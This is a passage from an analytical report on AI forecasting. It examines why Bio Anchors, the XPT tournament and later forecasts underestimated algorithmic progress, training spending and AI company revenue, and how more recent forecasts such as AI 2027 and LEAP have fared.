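Cotra, who made the algorithmic progress forecast that missed, also gave the clearest early warning about it. In the 2020 draft of Bio Anchors, Cotra wrote of having spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any of the other three main components. In May 2021 Cotra told Filan that, leaving aside the compute requirement, it was probably the worst of the three remaining estimates, and that there was "basically nothing to go on" in setting limits on the total gain. This counts as a flagged risk on the grades described above.

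### Algorithmic progress

A reader in 2020 might still have missed the warning and checked chip prices first, because Cotra warned at least as strongly about hardware. In a passage that Hadshar quotes, Cotra called the price forecasts the most likely of the numbers in the draft to be "knowably mistaken". The chip industry publishes detailed forecasts, but Cotra had neither read them nor interviewed a hardware expert. The price trend still turned out to be one of the better-forecast inputs, though its starting level was nearly ten times too low.

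Most readers checked neither. Cotra told Filan that almost all the criticism concerned how much weight each biological comparison should get, which she thought was appropriate. The comparisons did produce most of the spread in the results. The three based on brain-sized neural networks ran from about 10³¹ to 10³⁸ FLOP, depending mainly on how long a model must work before it gets feedback on whether it succeeded.

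But a wide spread doesn't necessarily move the median. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander points out that the highest and lowest comparisons cancel out, so keeping only the most plausible one barely changes the estimates. An error in the rate of algorithmic progress doesn't cancel out, because it makes the forecast date from every comparison too late.

Cotra tried to leave room for error by making the range for the size of a transformative model wide enough that ten years of algorithmic progress, in either direction, would change little. Ten years of progress is a 32-fold gain at Cotra's fastest rate, but a 59,000-fold gain at 3× a year. The low assumed rates therefore made the allowance for error too small, as well as making the forecast too slow.

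The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist noticed the weak input at the time, pointing out almost as an aside that the algorithmic forecast rested on one paper about image classifiers, and complaining that Cotra had spent time on the wrong things. Nostalgebraist's main argument was that Bio Anchors, despite its detail, mostly restated an assumption that Moore's law would continue.

Nostalgebraist identified the right input in an aside, but the main argument was about hardware, which caused little of the error. Nostalgebraist also didn't claim that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra expected, so accepting the criticism would have been a reason to widen the range but not to move its center.

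In November 2022, Marius Hobbhahn argued in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* that efficiency was improving faster than Cotra had assumed. His best guess was that it doubled every 1.3 to 1.6 years, compared with her 2 to 3.5. He argued that algorithms for Transformers were improving faster than those for vision, and that Cotra had left out the software that helps AI programs use chips well, such as compilers. He also expected AI to start improving its own algorithms.

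| Forecast | Doubling time | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | 2–3.5 years | 1.2–1.4× |
| Hobbhahn's best guess, 2022 | 1.3–1.6 years | 1.5–1.7× |
| Hobbhahn's aggressive case, 2022 | 1–1.3 years | 1.7–2× |
| Ho and colleagues' later estimate | 8.4 months | 2.7× |

Hobbhahn thought Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress was much too slow, but his own estimate was also too slow. His median date for affordable transformative AI was about 2036, 16 years earlier than the date he listed for Cotra's 2020 inputs. The earlier date isn't evidence that he had the algorithmic rate right, because he had also cut the size of the required model by a factor of about 30.

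His post came out two years after Bio Anchors and about two weeks after the XPT closed, so neither Cotra nor the XPT participants could have used it. Epoch AI could have used it, since it released the Direct Approach model six months after the post. That model did use ranges and faster rates.

The best data available to Cotra were Hernandez and Brown's figures for machine translation, which showed a halving time of six months. Cotra had sensible reasons to expect slower progress on a transformative task and so to include slow rates, but those reasons did not justify excluding fast ones. Testing a halving time of one year instead of two would have taken minutes and raised the ten-year gain from 32-fold to 1,024-fold.

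XPT participants also disagreed about the direction, though their question covered only image classifiers. Some expected efficiency gains to slow because researchers cared more about accuracy, or because a 44-fold improvement is hard to repeat. Others thought the technology was so young that large improvements were still possible. Hadshar reports that one team said "No one seems to know" and considered stagnation as plausible as continued exponential growth.

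There is therefore a strong case that Cotra should have used a wide range, but only a moderate case for centering it near 3× a year, because the one measurement suggesting such a rate came from a narrow task. Nobody had yet shown that efficiency gains grow with the size of the training run, so this part of the error remains a surprise.

### The people who expected scaling to work

Several people in and around AI companies had predicted that larger models would keep getting better. OpenAI reported in 2018 that the compute used in the largest training runs was doubling every few months, and warned against assuming that this growth would soon stop. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had publicly predicted by 2011 that human-level AI would arrive around 2028.

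The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen made the fullest argument in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, a 2020 essay written after GPT-3's release. Gwern argued that GPT-3's abilities had grown with its size and showed no sign of leveling off. In Gwern's view, OpenAI was betting on this trend, while richer laboratories such as DeepMind and Google Brain didn't believe in it enough to pay for a model that large.

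Bio Anchors also assumed that scaling would work, so these predictions don't show that the modelers missed something. They matter mainly for spending. If Gwern was right, the largest laboratories could raise their spending sharply as soon as they changed their minds. But Gwern didn't put a probability on this, and an outsider in 2020 had reason to discount optimism from companies that were raising money.

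Skeptics also had reasonable arguments. Cotra told Filan that some people thought deep learning couldn't lead to human-level AI, and therefore expected human-level AI to be perhaps 70 years away. In March 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* that scaling laws were only observed regularities that might stop holding, and that larger models still couldn't reason reliably.

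The evidence for scaling was fairly thin when Cotra used it. Kaplan and colleagues' largest model had about a billion parameters. GPT-3 had extended the pattern to 175 billion, and another paper had found a similar pattern in models that handle images as well as text, but all these models had much the same design. Cotra told Filan that the question was still open to some extent. The skeptics were wrong about whether more compute would help, but a forecaster in 2021 was right to give their view some weight.

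### Kokotajlo's story about 2026

In August 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the forecast *AI 2027*, published "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year story about AI. He reviewed it with the journalist Clara Collier in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026).

| Kokotajlo's story, 2021 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Excitement about AI grows through 2023, when revenue covers training costs of over $100 million | Broadly right; OpenAI's annualized revenue passed $2 billion by the end of 2023 |
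| The US and China fight over chip restrictions in 2024 | Right, but it began in 2022 |
| No substantially bigger models in 2024 | Wrong; developers trained some bigger models |
| The chip shortage eases in 2024 | Wrong; it got worse, especially for high-bandwidth memory |
| By 2025, developers care more about letting models work longer before answering than about making them bigger | Largely right |
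| AI propaganda splits the internet into separate political camps | Mostly wrong |

Collier counts Kokotajlo's prediction about training costs as correct, but that depends on the costing method. Cottier and colleagues estimate that GPT-4 cost $40 million to train, or roughly twice that at rental prices. Even so, Kokotajlo had imagined a commercial AI boom in 2023, while XPT participants, forecasting a year after he wrote, still expected the most expensive training run to cost $35 million at the end of 2024.

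Kokotajlo's prediction for 2025 is the best early description of reasoning models. He thought developers would first train text-predicting models to hold conversations, then train them to write notes to themselves, making gradual progress toward a better answer. After that, several copies of a model would divide up a task and check one another's work. He told Collier that he had simply asked what the obvious next step was each time.

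Kokotajlo extrapolated the growth in model size from Cotra's work, so the two shouldn't count as separate warnings about it. He admitted that he was lucky to get some of the exact years right, and that anyone who tells a whole story about the future will get many details wrong. His errors about chip supply and larger models concern inputs that forecasting models use.

The story gave no probabilities and no data to support its argument for reasoning models. Both reasoning models and a commercial boom in 2023 therefore count as "conceivable" rather than "argued" on the grading scale. A modeler who read the story in 2021 would have had a reason to allow for new ways of using compute, but no way to tell how much they would add.

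### How Cotra reached $1 billion

Cotra's forecast of a $1 billion training run by 2025 started from a guess that the largest run for an unreleased model had already cost $2–8 million. That run would have been two to eight times larger than the one for AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, which used about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP. Hadshar quotes Cotra as thinking it "quite likely" that somebody would complete a $20 million run by the end of 2020 and an $80 million one by the end of 2021.

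These early checkpoints account for most of the error. GPT-3 cost $4.6 million in 2020, and the largest known runs in early 2022 had cost about $10 million, an eighth of Cotra's figure of $80 million for 2021. Cotra's forecast then reached $1 billion in the next three or four years, which required spending to grow 1.9× to 2.3× a year, about as fast as the record cost has grown since GPT-4. Cotra was roughly right about the later growth but started from too high a figure, unless companies had secretly completed much more expensive runs.

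Cotra also considered whether companies could afford such growth. Excitement about deep learning seemed sufficient for several companies to spend a few hundred million dollars on a run that produced promising research but little revenue. By 2040, Cotra thought, one company might spend hundreds of billions of dollars on a project to build transformative AI, and the argument went in four steps:

1. At the end of 2019, Microsoft and Alphabet each had more than $100 billion in cash, and Facebook and Amazon each had more than $50 billion.
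2. Such companies were worth about ten times their cash, or close to $1 trillion.
3. A company might borrow 10% to 50% of its value for a sufficiently promising project, which would add $100–500 billion.
4. The full project would cost 2 to 10 times as much as its final training run, so about $100 billion might go to that run.

Cotra based the long-run limit, 1% of the largest economy's GDP, on government megaprojects. The Manhattan Project had cost about 1.7% of one year's US GDP, spread over five years, and the Apollo program about 3.6% over its four peak years.

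When Filan asked how much the spending estimates mattered, Cotra tried several in a spreadsheet during the interview. Starting from $100 billion instead of $1 billion raised the probability of transformative AI within five years from 3% to 10%. Doubling spending every year instead of every two and a half years raised the probability by 2036 only from 20% to 25%. By this test, faster growth in spending didn't seem to change the near-term forecast much, though spending reached the 1% limit in 2035 instead of about 2050.

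In August 2022 Cotra became a little less confident of a $1 billion training run by 2025, because a market downturn had hit technology companies especially hard. The change was in the right direction, but the downturn was a poor guide to later spending, since the cloud companies' capital spending dipped for only a year.

A minority of XPT participants also expected training costs to grow quickly. According to one team's summary, they followed Cotra and looked at what companies could afford, AI's demonstrated earning potential, and past government spending on megaprojects. Others mentioned competition between rich companies, or between the United States and China. Competition and company budgets turned out to matter a great deal, but the largest training runs so far haven't needed a government project on the scale of Apollo.

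Participants therefore had a published argument with figures from company accounts. They could also have known that Microsoft had announced a $1 billion investment in OpenAI in 2019, 14 times the top of the superforecasters' range for a single run. They could have allowed for Cotra's forecast without believing it. If a forecaster had given a 10% chance to a world where the median cost was $300 million, Cotra's conservative figure, and had expected much less otherwise, their 95th percentile would have been about $300 million instead of $70 million.

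### Why others expected spending to slow

The majority had good arguments too. The most influential concerned the trend in OpenAI's 2018 analysis. Hadshar gives its doubling time as 3.6 months, which means growth of about 10× a year. Ryan Carey argued in a 2018 note for AI Impacts that such growth would soon become unaffordable. Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reached a similar conclusion in January 2022, calculating that if the trend continued, a single training run would, before the end of the decade, cost more than the US economy produces in a year.

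This was right about the trend they studied, but the date when spending becomes unaffordable depends heavily on the growth rate. The table shows when a run would cost $200 billion, which one XPT team considered beyond any company's budget, if costs grew from AlphaZero's $10 million in December 2017.

| Growth in cost per year | Years needed | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 10×, if costs followed OpenAI's compute trend | 4.3 | 2022 |
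| 4×, Cotra's forecast to 2025 | 7.1 | 2025 |
| 2.4×, Cottier and colleagues' later estimate | 11.3 | 2029 |

The team that rejected the older trend as absurd mistook the end of 10× growth for the end of fast growth, and compared the trend only with a plateau of about $10 million. Epoch AI later found that growth in the compute of the ten largest models had slowed in about 2018, but only to 4.2× a year. A forecaster could have found a similar rate in 2022, because Jaime Sevilla and colleagues had published an analysis that February in which training compute doubled about every six months, or 4× a year.

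A second argument relied on Hoffmann and colleagues' finding that a model needs about 20 tokens of text per parameter. One XPT team thought there would not be enough text to train models much larger than 100 billion parameters, and expected GPT-4 to be only slightly bigger than Chinchilla. This was a reasonable use of the best scaling research available at the time.

The cost estimate was also very sensitive to how much text developers could find. A model with 100 billion parameters needs 2 trillion tokens and about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would cost $2.4 million at GPT-4's 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. If developers have ten times as much text, they can also train ten times as many parameters on it, so the run costs 100 times as much, or $240 million. A tenfold error in the estimated supply of text can therefore move the estimated cost from far below the $178 million Metaculus recorded to above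 it.

Under the same rule, GPT-4's estimated compute would be enough to train a model on about 8 trillion tokens, four times the supposed limit. Developers found more usable text than the team expected. Nvidia's 4-bit test, for example, used 10 trillion tokens.

Participants also pointed to cost-cutting at Meta and Google. They were right that budgets would tighten, but a $178 million training run would have taken only about 0.1% of the five largest cloud companies' capital spending in 2023. Companies could cut their budgets and still pay for much larger runs, so cost-cutting was weak evidence about the cost of the largest run.

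Others expected cheaper chips and better algorithms to hold costs down. Costs would stay down if developers wanted a model of fixed ability at the lowest price, but developers competing to build the best model have a reason to spend the savings on more computation. Training compute has grown about 5× a year and price-performance 1.49×, so cheaper computation has covered only about a quarter of the growth on a logarithmic scale, and developers have paid for the rest.

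One team suggested that researchers had been showing off with expensive models and that companies would soon "come to their senses". This was plausible, because companies had little revenue from these models in 2022. The forecast depended heavily on whether customers would pay, which started to become clear when ChatGPT was released a month after the tournament closed.

There were informed arguments on both sides in October 2022, so a modeler should have given a wide range. There is strong evidence that the superforecasters' upper limit was foreseeably too low. The evidence that their median should have been several times higher is much weaker, because GPT-4's cost was secret and Cotra had just become more cautious.

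### Yudkowsky's objection to Bio Anchors

In December 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky published what is probably the best-known criticism of Bio Anchors. He compared Cotra's method with Moravec's failed 1988 forecast and argued that the computation in brains or in evolution is of little use for predicting when people will build AI. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* separates this argument from two predictions he made: that a new approach to AI would emerge that Cotra's measure of algorithmic progress couldn't capture, and that transformative AI would arrive sooner than Cotra expected.

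The new approach hadn't appeared by February 2026, when Alexander wrote. Reasoning models changed how developers used compute, but Alexander didn't consider them the kind of break Yudkowsky had in mind. Developers had continued to improve AI with more compute and better versions of known methods, much as Cotra assumed, so Cotra has done better on this claim so far.

Yudkowsky's argument for an earlier date didn't depend entirely on a new approach, though. He reasoned that if existing methods would take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find something better before then. AI could therefore arrive early by either of two routes. Suppose existing methods have a 50% chance of producing transformative AI by 2050, and a new approach independently has a 30% chance. The chance that at least one succeeds is:

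1 − 0.5 × 0.7 = 65%

A forecast that considers only how a single AI model could transform the economy will tend to give too late a date. Cotra acknowledged this to Filan, saying that several specialized systems might together transform the economy before any single model could. But Cotra also said that progress might be delayed because developers could lack suitable data and training environments even after they could afford the computation. A forecast that added the other routes but left out such obstacles would give too early a date.

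Alexander considers Yudkowsky's reasoning basically correct because most forecasts have since moved to dates before 2050. The event itself is still in the future, so that shift is evidence about what forecasters now believe. It is also little evidence about the inputs. In Alexander's summary, Yudkowsky gave no faster rate for spending, prices or algorithms, so a modeler who agreed with him would have become less confident in the model but wouldn't have learned which number to change.

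### Feedback from investors

Before spending surged, Cotra had described part of the feedback effect. In the 2020 draft, Cotra considered how much a company would pay given the "enormous incentive" of a possible transformative model. In the 2021 interview, Filan said that willingness to spend depends on what the money can buy. Cotra agreed, and said the spending estimates assumed people already believed they had a good chance of building something extraordinary.

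Cotra said a better version would work out how much profit a company could keep from a transformative model, how much it could borrow, and how uncertain its leaders would still be. It would also track the revenue that AI companies were returning to investors. XPT participants made a simpler form of this point, suggesting that developers would spend more as AI created more value.

Cotra noted the effect of beliefs and revenue on spending but left it out of the calculation. A modeler in 2020 could have included it roughly by giving spending one growth rate if AI products succeeded and another if they failed. Estimating the probability of success would have been much harder, and so would predicting that cloud companies would spend hundreds of billions of dollars before AI earned much. The case that Cotra should have modeled this feedback is therefore moderate.

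None of these critics warned that published forecasts might persuade companies to spend more. Sutskever had used a forecast this way in a 2017 email, but the email was still private. Since forecasts seem to have been only one influence among several, this omission probably had little effect on the models' accuracy.

### Number formats

The switch to shorter numbers was the best anticipated of these changes. Cotra estimated a twofold gain from 8-bit arithmetic, and also expected chips designed for deep learning to bring a one-time improvement of about sixfold within five to ten years. A sixfold improvement spread over six and a half years would by itself raise price-performance by 32% a year, the rate in Bio Anchors. Hadshar notes that Cotra took these improvements into account, whereas the XPT didn't ask participants to do so in its question about retail chip prices.

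Hobbhahn also overlooked the issue two years later. He thought Cotra was too optimistic about hardware and lengthened the doubling time from 2.5 years to 2.8. This was his only objection that moved the forecast arrival of AI later. In December 2023 he wrote that the change was probably wrong, because he had measured chips by their 32-bit speed when developers were using shorter formats and tensor cores.

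Eight people had given him feedback or discussed the post with him, including Anson Ho and Tamay Besiroglu, who later measured algorithmic progress together. So the format problem was easy to miss, even for people who worked on AI trends. But anyone who had read Cotra's page on chips could have asked which format a price referred to, and the XPT's organizers could have specified one in their question. Cotra's list didn't extend to 4-bit training, but it was a further step in the same direction.

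### The verdict for each cause

The error from basing ranges on short histories was the easiest for a careful modeler to reduce, because doing so required no forecast of AI. Farmer and Lafond had published their formula in 2015, so Cotra could have used it in 2020 and the XPT participants in 2022. Hobbhahn applied a similar idea to Bio Anchors when he objected that its key rates were fixed values, and he gave his personal forecast a wider spread for that reason.

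In the table, a structural surprise is something that a modeler would probably still have missed after taking the best earlier warning seriously.

| Cause | Best earlier warning | Grade | Case that modelers should have allowed for it | Structural surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranges from short histories | Farmer and Lafond's formula, 2015 | Argued | Strong | None |
| Algorithmic rate taken from image classifiers | Cotra's own caveat and Hernandez and Brown's translation result, 2020 | Flagged | Strong for a wider range, moderate for a faster central rate | Efficiency gains that grow with scale |
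| Reasoning models | Kokotajlo's story, 2021 | Conceivable | Weak | How much they would add |
| Cost of the largest training run | Cotra's argument from company budgets, 2020 | Argued | Strong for a higher upper limit, weak for a higher median | GPT-4's secret cost |
| Investment boom after ChatGPT | Kokotajlo's story, 2021 | Conceivable | Weak | Hundreds of billions of dollars in spending ahead of revenue |
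| Feedback from beliefs and revenue | Cotra's draft, 2020, and interview with Filan, 2021 | Flagged | Moderate | How early investors would respond |
| Feedback from published forecasts | None among these critics | Absent | Weak | The effect itself, probably small |
| Number formats | Cotra's note on 8-bit arithmetic, 2020 | Flagged | Strong | How soon 4-bit training would work |

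## Whether later forecasts avoided the same errors

Forecasters from 2024 on knew about scaling laws, ChatGPT and the start of the investment boom. If those surprises fully explain the earlier misses, ranges published afterward should contain the outcome about as often as the forecasters said they would. If forecasters also set ranges too narrowly, or overlook that success attracts investment, outcomes should keep exceeding the ranges.

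Most later forecasts with known results concern benchmark scores or revenue, not the inputs to compute models. A benchmark score reflects compute, algorithms and data, so errors in forecasting those inputs can cancel out. Revenue helps pay for chips, so it is relevant to the feedback between success and spending, but revenue forecasts can't show whether forecasters now estimate training costs correctly.

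### A survey about 2025

Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked people to forecast AI's progress over the following year. Most of the 421 respondents had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Respondents could add an 80% range to each forecast, and Epoch AI later compared the forecasts with the results.

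| Quantity at the end of 2025 | Value given in the survey | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% ranges that held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research (experts' reference solution = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld, everyday computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
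| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |

Across the five benchmarks, 81% of the ranges contained the actual result, almost exactly the intended share. People usually do much worse in studies of overprecision. But fewer than half of the respondents gave a usable range, and those who did may have thought harder about the questions. All 684 ranges were also forecasts of the same five outcomes, so they amount to only five tests.

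The close match on FrontierMath was partly luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, a model that raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result before the announcement and about 10% above it afterward. As with number formats, the forecast and the outcome were not measured in quite the same way. The 24% came from OpenAI's own test, but the final result came from Epoch AI's test, which gave o3 about 19%.

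### Revenue

The revenue forecast was too low by a factor of 1.9. The respondents' general outlook can't explain this error, because they expected very fast progress in AI and overestimated how many Americans would call technology the country's most important problem. Cotra, who finished third in the survey, reported on the blog Planned Obsolescence that she had overestimated nearly every benchmark but had forecast revenue of only about $17 billion.

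Part of the error came from an old starting figure. The survey's $4.7 billion figure used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and by December the companies' revenue was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4× growth from the survey's figure, while revenue actually grew about 4.8× from the December figure. If respondents would have applied the same multiple to the newer figure, the old starting point accounts for 48% of the error on a logarithmic scale, and underestimated growth accounts for 52%. XPT participants had a similar problem when they took $10 million as the current cost of the largest training run.

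Respondents also had very little history to work from. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's revenue grew more than tenfold in 2023, and that the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew 3.1× in 2024. Repeating the 2024 rate would have given about $20 billion for 2025, while averaging 10× and 3.1× on a logarithmic scale would have given about $36 billion. The outcome was between the two, so a range that accounted for growth in both years would have contained it.

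Growth then sped up again. You and Bye put the two companies' combined annualized revenue at $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August, which is equivalent to growing 7.5× a year. One explanation they consider is that coding agents, which write and test software with little supervision, became much more useful around the release of Anthropic's Opus 4.5 in late 2025. They compare this with ChatGPT's effect on revenue three years earlier.

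A second surge of this kind suggests that ChatGPT was not a one-off. Forecasters in 2024 could hardly have known which product would cause the next surge, but after ChatGPT they could have allowed for one.

In early 2026, Epoch AI tested for a break in Anthropic's revenue trend and found weak evidence, based on a few months of data, that growth had slowed in July 2025 to 7× a year. At that rate, revenue would have risen from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to about $28 billion by the end of July 2026. Growth instead became much faster, and revenue reportedly reached $65 billion.

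Some forecasters found even the old trend hard to believe. In a discussion of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the group behind *AI 2027*, someone replied that steady exponential growth would take Anthropic to $100 billion and OpenAI to $60 billion by the end of 2026. The group weighed this against "common sense and napkin math" and had no confident answer. By August, OpenAI was above $40 billion and had tripled in a year, a rate that would put it close to $60 billion in December. Anthropic seemed likely to pass $100 billion.

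Cotra responded to the miss by giving a wide range for December 2026. The median for the three companies' annualized revenue was $110 billion, with a 60% range of $60–300 billion. Stretching that to a 90% range in the same proportions would give about $34–780 billion. If OpenAI and Anthropic grow at between 3× and 7.5× a year after August, their annualized revenue will be roughly $150–240 billion at the end of 2026, which is above Cotra's median but within the range.

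The revenue misses support the idea that forecasters underestimate how much AI's success increases spending on it. A forecasting model that based training budgets on the survey's revenue forecast would have underestimated the available money by about half. But these misses are not evidence that published forecasts increased spending.

### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the XPT, now surveys 339 experts every month, along with superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduced this panel, known as LEAP. Most of LEAP's questions concern later years, but AI has already exceeded some of the forecasts.

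One later forecast was for LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI* reports that in late 2025 the median expert expected the best score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% in 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. However, the benchmark is coarse. A reader pointed out that this version had only 15 problems, that GPT-5.2 solved five of them, and that earlier models had already solved three between them.

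LEAP also asked about the 80% time horizon, which the testing organization METR uses to measure AI models. It is the length of software task that a model completes 80% of the time, with length measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The longest time horizon of any model was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median year-end forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. The experts' median implied a doubling about every seven months. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos.

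The panelists had lived through the boom, but their forecasts still proved too low within weeks. This suggests that not having seen the boom wasn't the only reason forecasters did badly. However, the published results are mostly medians, so they can show that the forecasts were centered too low but not that the ranges were too narrow.

### Eighteen months of forecasts

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared forecasts from several groups with progress up to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd estimates that events leaders expected within six months took six to 18 months.

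Most of the revenue forecasts were again too low. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd's median for the leading companies, $225 billion, may turn out to be too high.

Todd had also joined LEAP in August 2025, and forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026. This was higher than most panelists' forecasts, but AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. AI Digest's respondents had forecast 40% for 2025 several months before Todd made his forecast. Since some forecasters had already given a much higher number, a lack of information can't fully explain the low forecasts.

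Todd gives two reasons for the error. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd often chose a number halfway between the fast trend and the older, slower one. Todd also misjudged how low scores grow. If progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a score that doubles from 2% to 4% will later double from 10% to 20% in the same amount of time, rather than rise only to 12%. Forecasts made after Todd corrected both mistakes were more accurate.

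However, an October review of forecasts for December will overstate the share that were too low. Record scores can only rise, so a forecast that is too low can be proven wrong by July, while one that is too high can't be proven wrong until the deadline. Even if forecasters erred equally often in each direction, nearly all the errors visible by October would be on the low side. A forecast of 32% is still a large error when the score is already 94%, but the overall pattern may prove less one-sided than it looks in October.

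Todd published ranges as well as medians. Three of the five outcomes fell inside the ranges, and the other two were much higher. Most of the other forecasts in the review are single figures. For example, in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked proof, found by AI agents, that solved the Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow. The median was about 28 years too late, but it doesn't show how many researchers had thought 2026 possible.

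### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Its forecasts allow a different check because they predicted faster progress than almost anyone else expected. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) estimated how fast each measured quantity had moved compared with the scenario. At a pace of 0.65, a change that takes a year in the scenario takes about 18 months in reality.

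| Prediction in the scenario | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| $18 billion in annualized revenue for the leading company in 2025 | About $20 billion |
| A $500 billion company valuation by June 2025 | OpenAI reached it by October |
| 80% time horizon | 1.04 or 0.66 times the predicted pace, depending on which version of the forecast is used |
| Growth in compute | Mostly on pace |

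The overall estimate was about 0.65 of the forecast pace, and rose to 0.75 in July as more data came in. Averaging by category gave 0.58 to 0.66, while averaging individual predictions gave 0.75 because many of them concerned compute, which was mostly on pace. The time-horizon forecast has two versions because the original graph contained an error.

AI was also speeding up AI research less than forecast, mainly because Lifland and Kokotajlo had lowered their estimate of what the speedup was in early 2025. By the end of the year, the speedup had reached about the level they originally thought it started from. The forecast's starting level was wrong, as in the XPT and the revenue survey, but here it was too high.

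The slower pace doesn't count as a miss because, as Todd points out, the scenario described the writers' single most likely path, and their median dates were later. Although the scenario was too fast overall, it underestimated revenue. It put the largest AI company's annualized revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Forecasters with very different views of AI's abilities all underestimated revenue, so the cause is more likely to be how people forecast fast-growing revenue than skepticism about AI.

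### Forecasts of the inputs themselves

Few later ranges cover the inputs that fell outside their earlier ranges. The most useful is for growth in training spending. After ChatGPT and GPT-4, Epoch AI replaced the earlier range with one of 146–246% a year, or about 2.5× to 3.5×.

| Measure of spending growth | Growth per year | Compared with the new range |
|---|---|---|
| Record training cost since GPT-4 | 2.0× | Below |
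| Cottier and colleagues' trend since 2016 | 2.4× | Just below |
| Cottier and Rahman's 2024 estimate | 2.8× | Inside |
| Epoch AI's dashboard, late 2026 | 3.5× | At the top |

Record costs since GPT-4 are the fairest test, because the other measures include years before the forecast. By that measure, Epoch AI overcorrected, though the record may be incomplete. The center of the new range was far from that of the old one, but the new range was proportionally no wider. In both, the highest growth factor was about 1.4 times the lowest. One would expect this if narrow ranges were a separate problem from the surprise of ChatGPT.

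Central estimates of compute have been more accurate. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected that the world's AI compute would grow 2.25× a year and the leading company's share 1.5×, which would increase that company's compute 3.4× a year. The computing power of AI chips sold has grown about 2.5× a year, close to the projected 2.25×. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* reports that OpenAI's president testified the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. If each dollar also buys 49% more computation than in 2025, OpenAI's compute would grow about 4.5×, somewhat faster than the projected 3.4×.

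Other forecasts of inputs are less encouraging. Stock analysts kept expecting capital spending to slow long after the boom began. LEAP's median expert expected the capacity of the world's largest data centers to grow from 36 gigawatts in 2024 to 92 by the end of 2030, or only 17% a year. OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027 was a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts. If that means about 12, OpenAI alone would add 10 gigawatts in two years, nearly a fifth of the growth the experts expected worldwide from 2024 to 2030. The experts' forecast can't be judged for years, and OpenAI may fall short of its plan, but the experts again seem to be predicting an early slowdown.

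### How current models handle the causes

The AI Futures model, which the *AI 2027* group released in December 2025, predicts when AI could replace a leading company's entire coding staff. It extends METR's time horizons to estimate the effective compute this would take, and runs Monte Carlo simulations with different settings. In the model, better AI speeds up research into algorithms, so faster growth in compute also brings faster algorithmic progress, a link that Bio Anchors lacked.

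However, compute and research staff follow preset paths whose growth slows over time, so success doesn't bring in more money. You and Bye mention that the group has since proposed a model relating revenue to the automation of coding, but revenue is used there to estimate how close AI is to automating coding, not to calculate how many chips a company can buy. An unexpected hit product would therefore not raise spending in the model, whereas it would in Davidson's model or in GATE, where, as Epoch AI explains, investment and automation reinforce each other.

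The model's ranges are much wider than those in the older forecasts. Eli Lifland, one of its developers, gave an 80% range of mid-2027 to 2085 for full coding automation, with a median of mid-2032. The upper end from the model alone was 2062, and Lifland extended it mainly to allow for unknown mistakes and shortages of data. The AI Futures Project, the group that developed the model, says late dates are spread out partly because compute and staff grow more slowly in the later years of the forecast. The upper end thus depends on the assumption that growth will slow, the same assumption that made earlier spending forecasts too low.

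A range from one model also leaves out the chance that the model has the wrong structure. The group's December model put the median for full coding automation three to five years later than its April model did. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, changes to the model, mostly in how it treats automated research, shifted the group's views more than new evidence did.

Epoch AI's projections to 2030 are simpler and extend recent trends. Epoch AI counts notable models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, the first of which was xAI's Grok 3 in February 2025. If trends continue, there will be about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Spending doesn't respond to results in this kind of projection, but extending training compute as a single series avoids having to guess how chip numbers, chip speed and run length change together, because the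 past data already include their combined effect.

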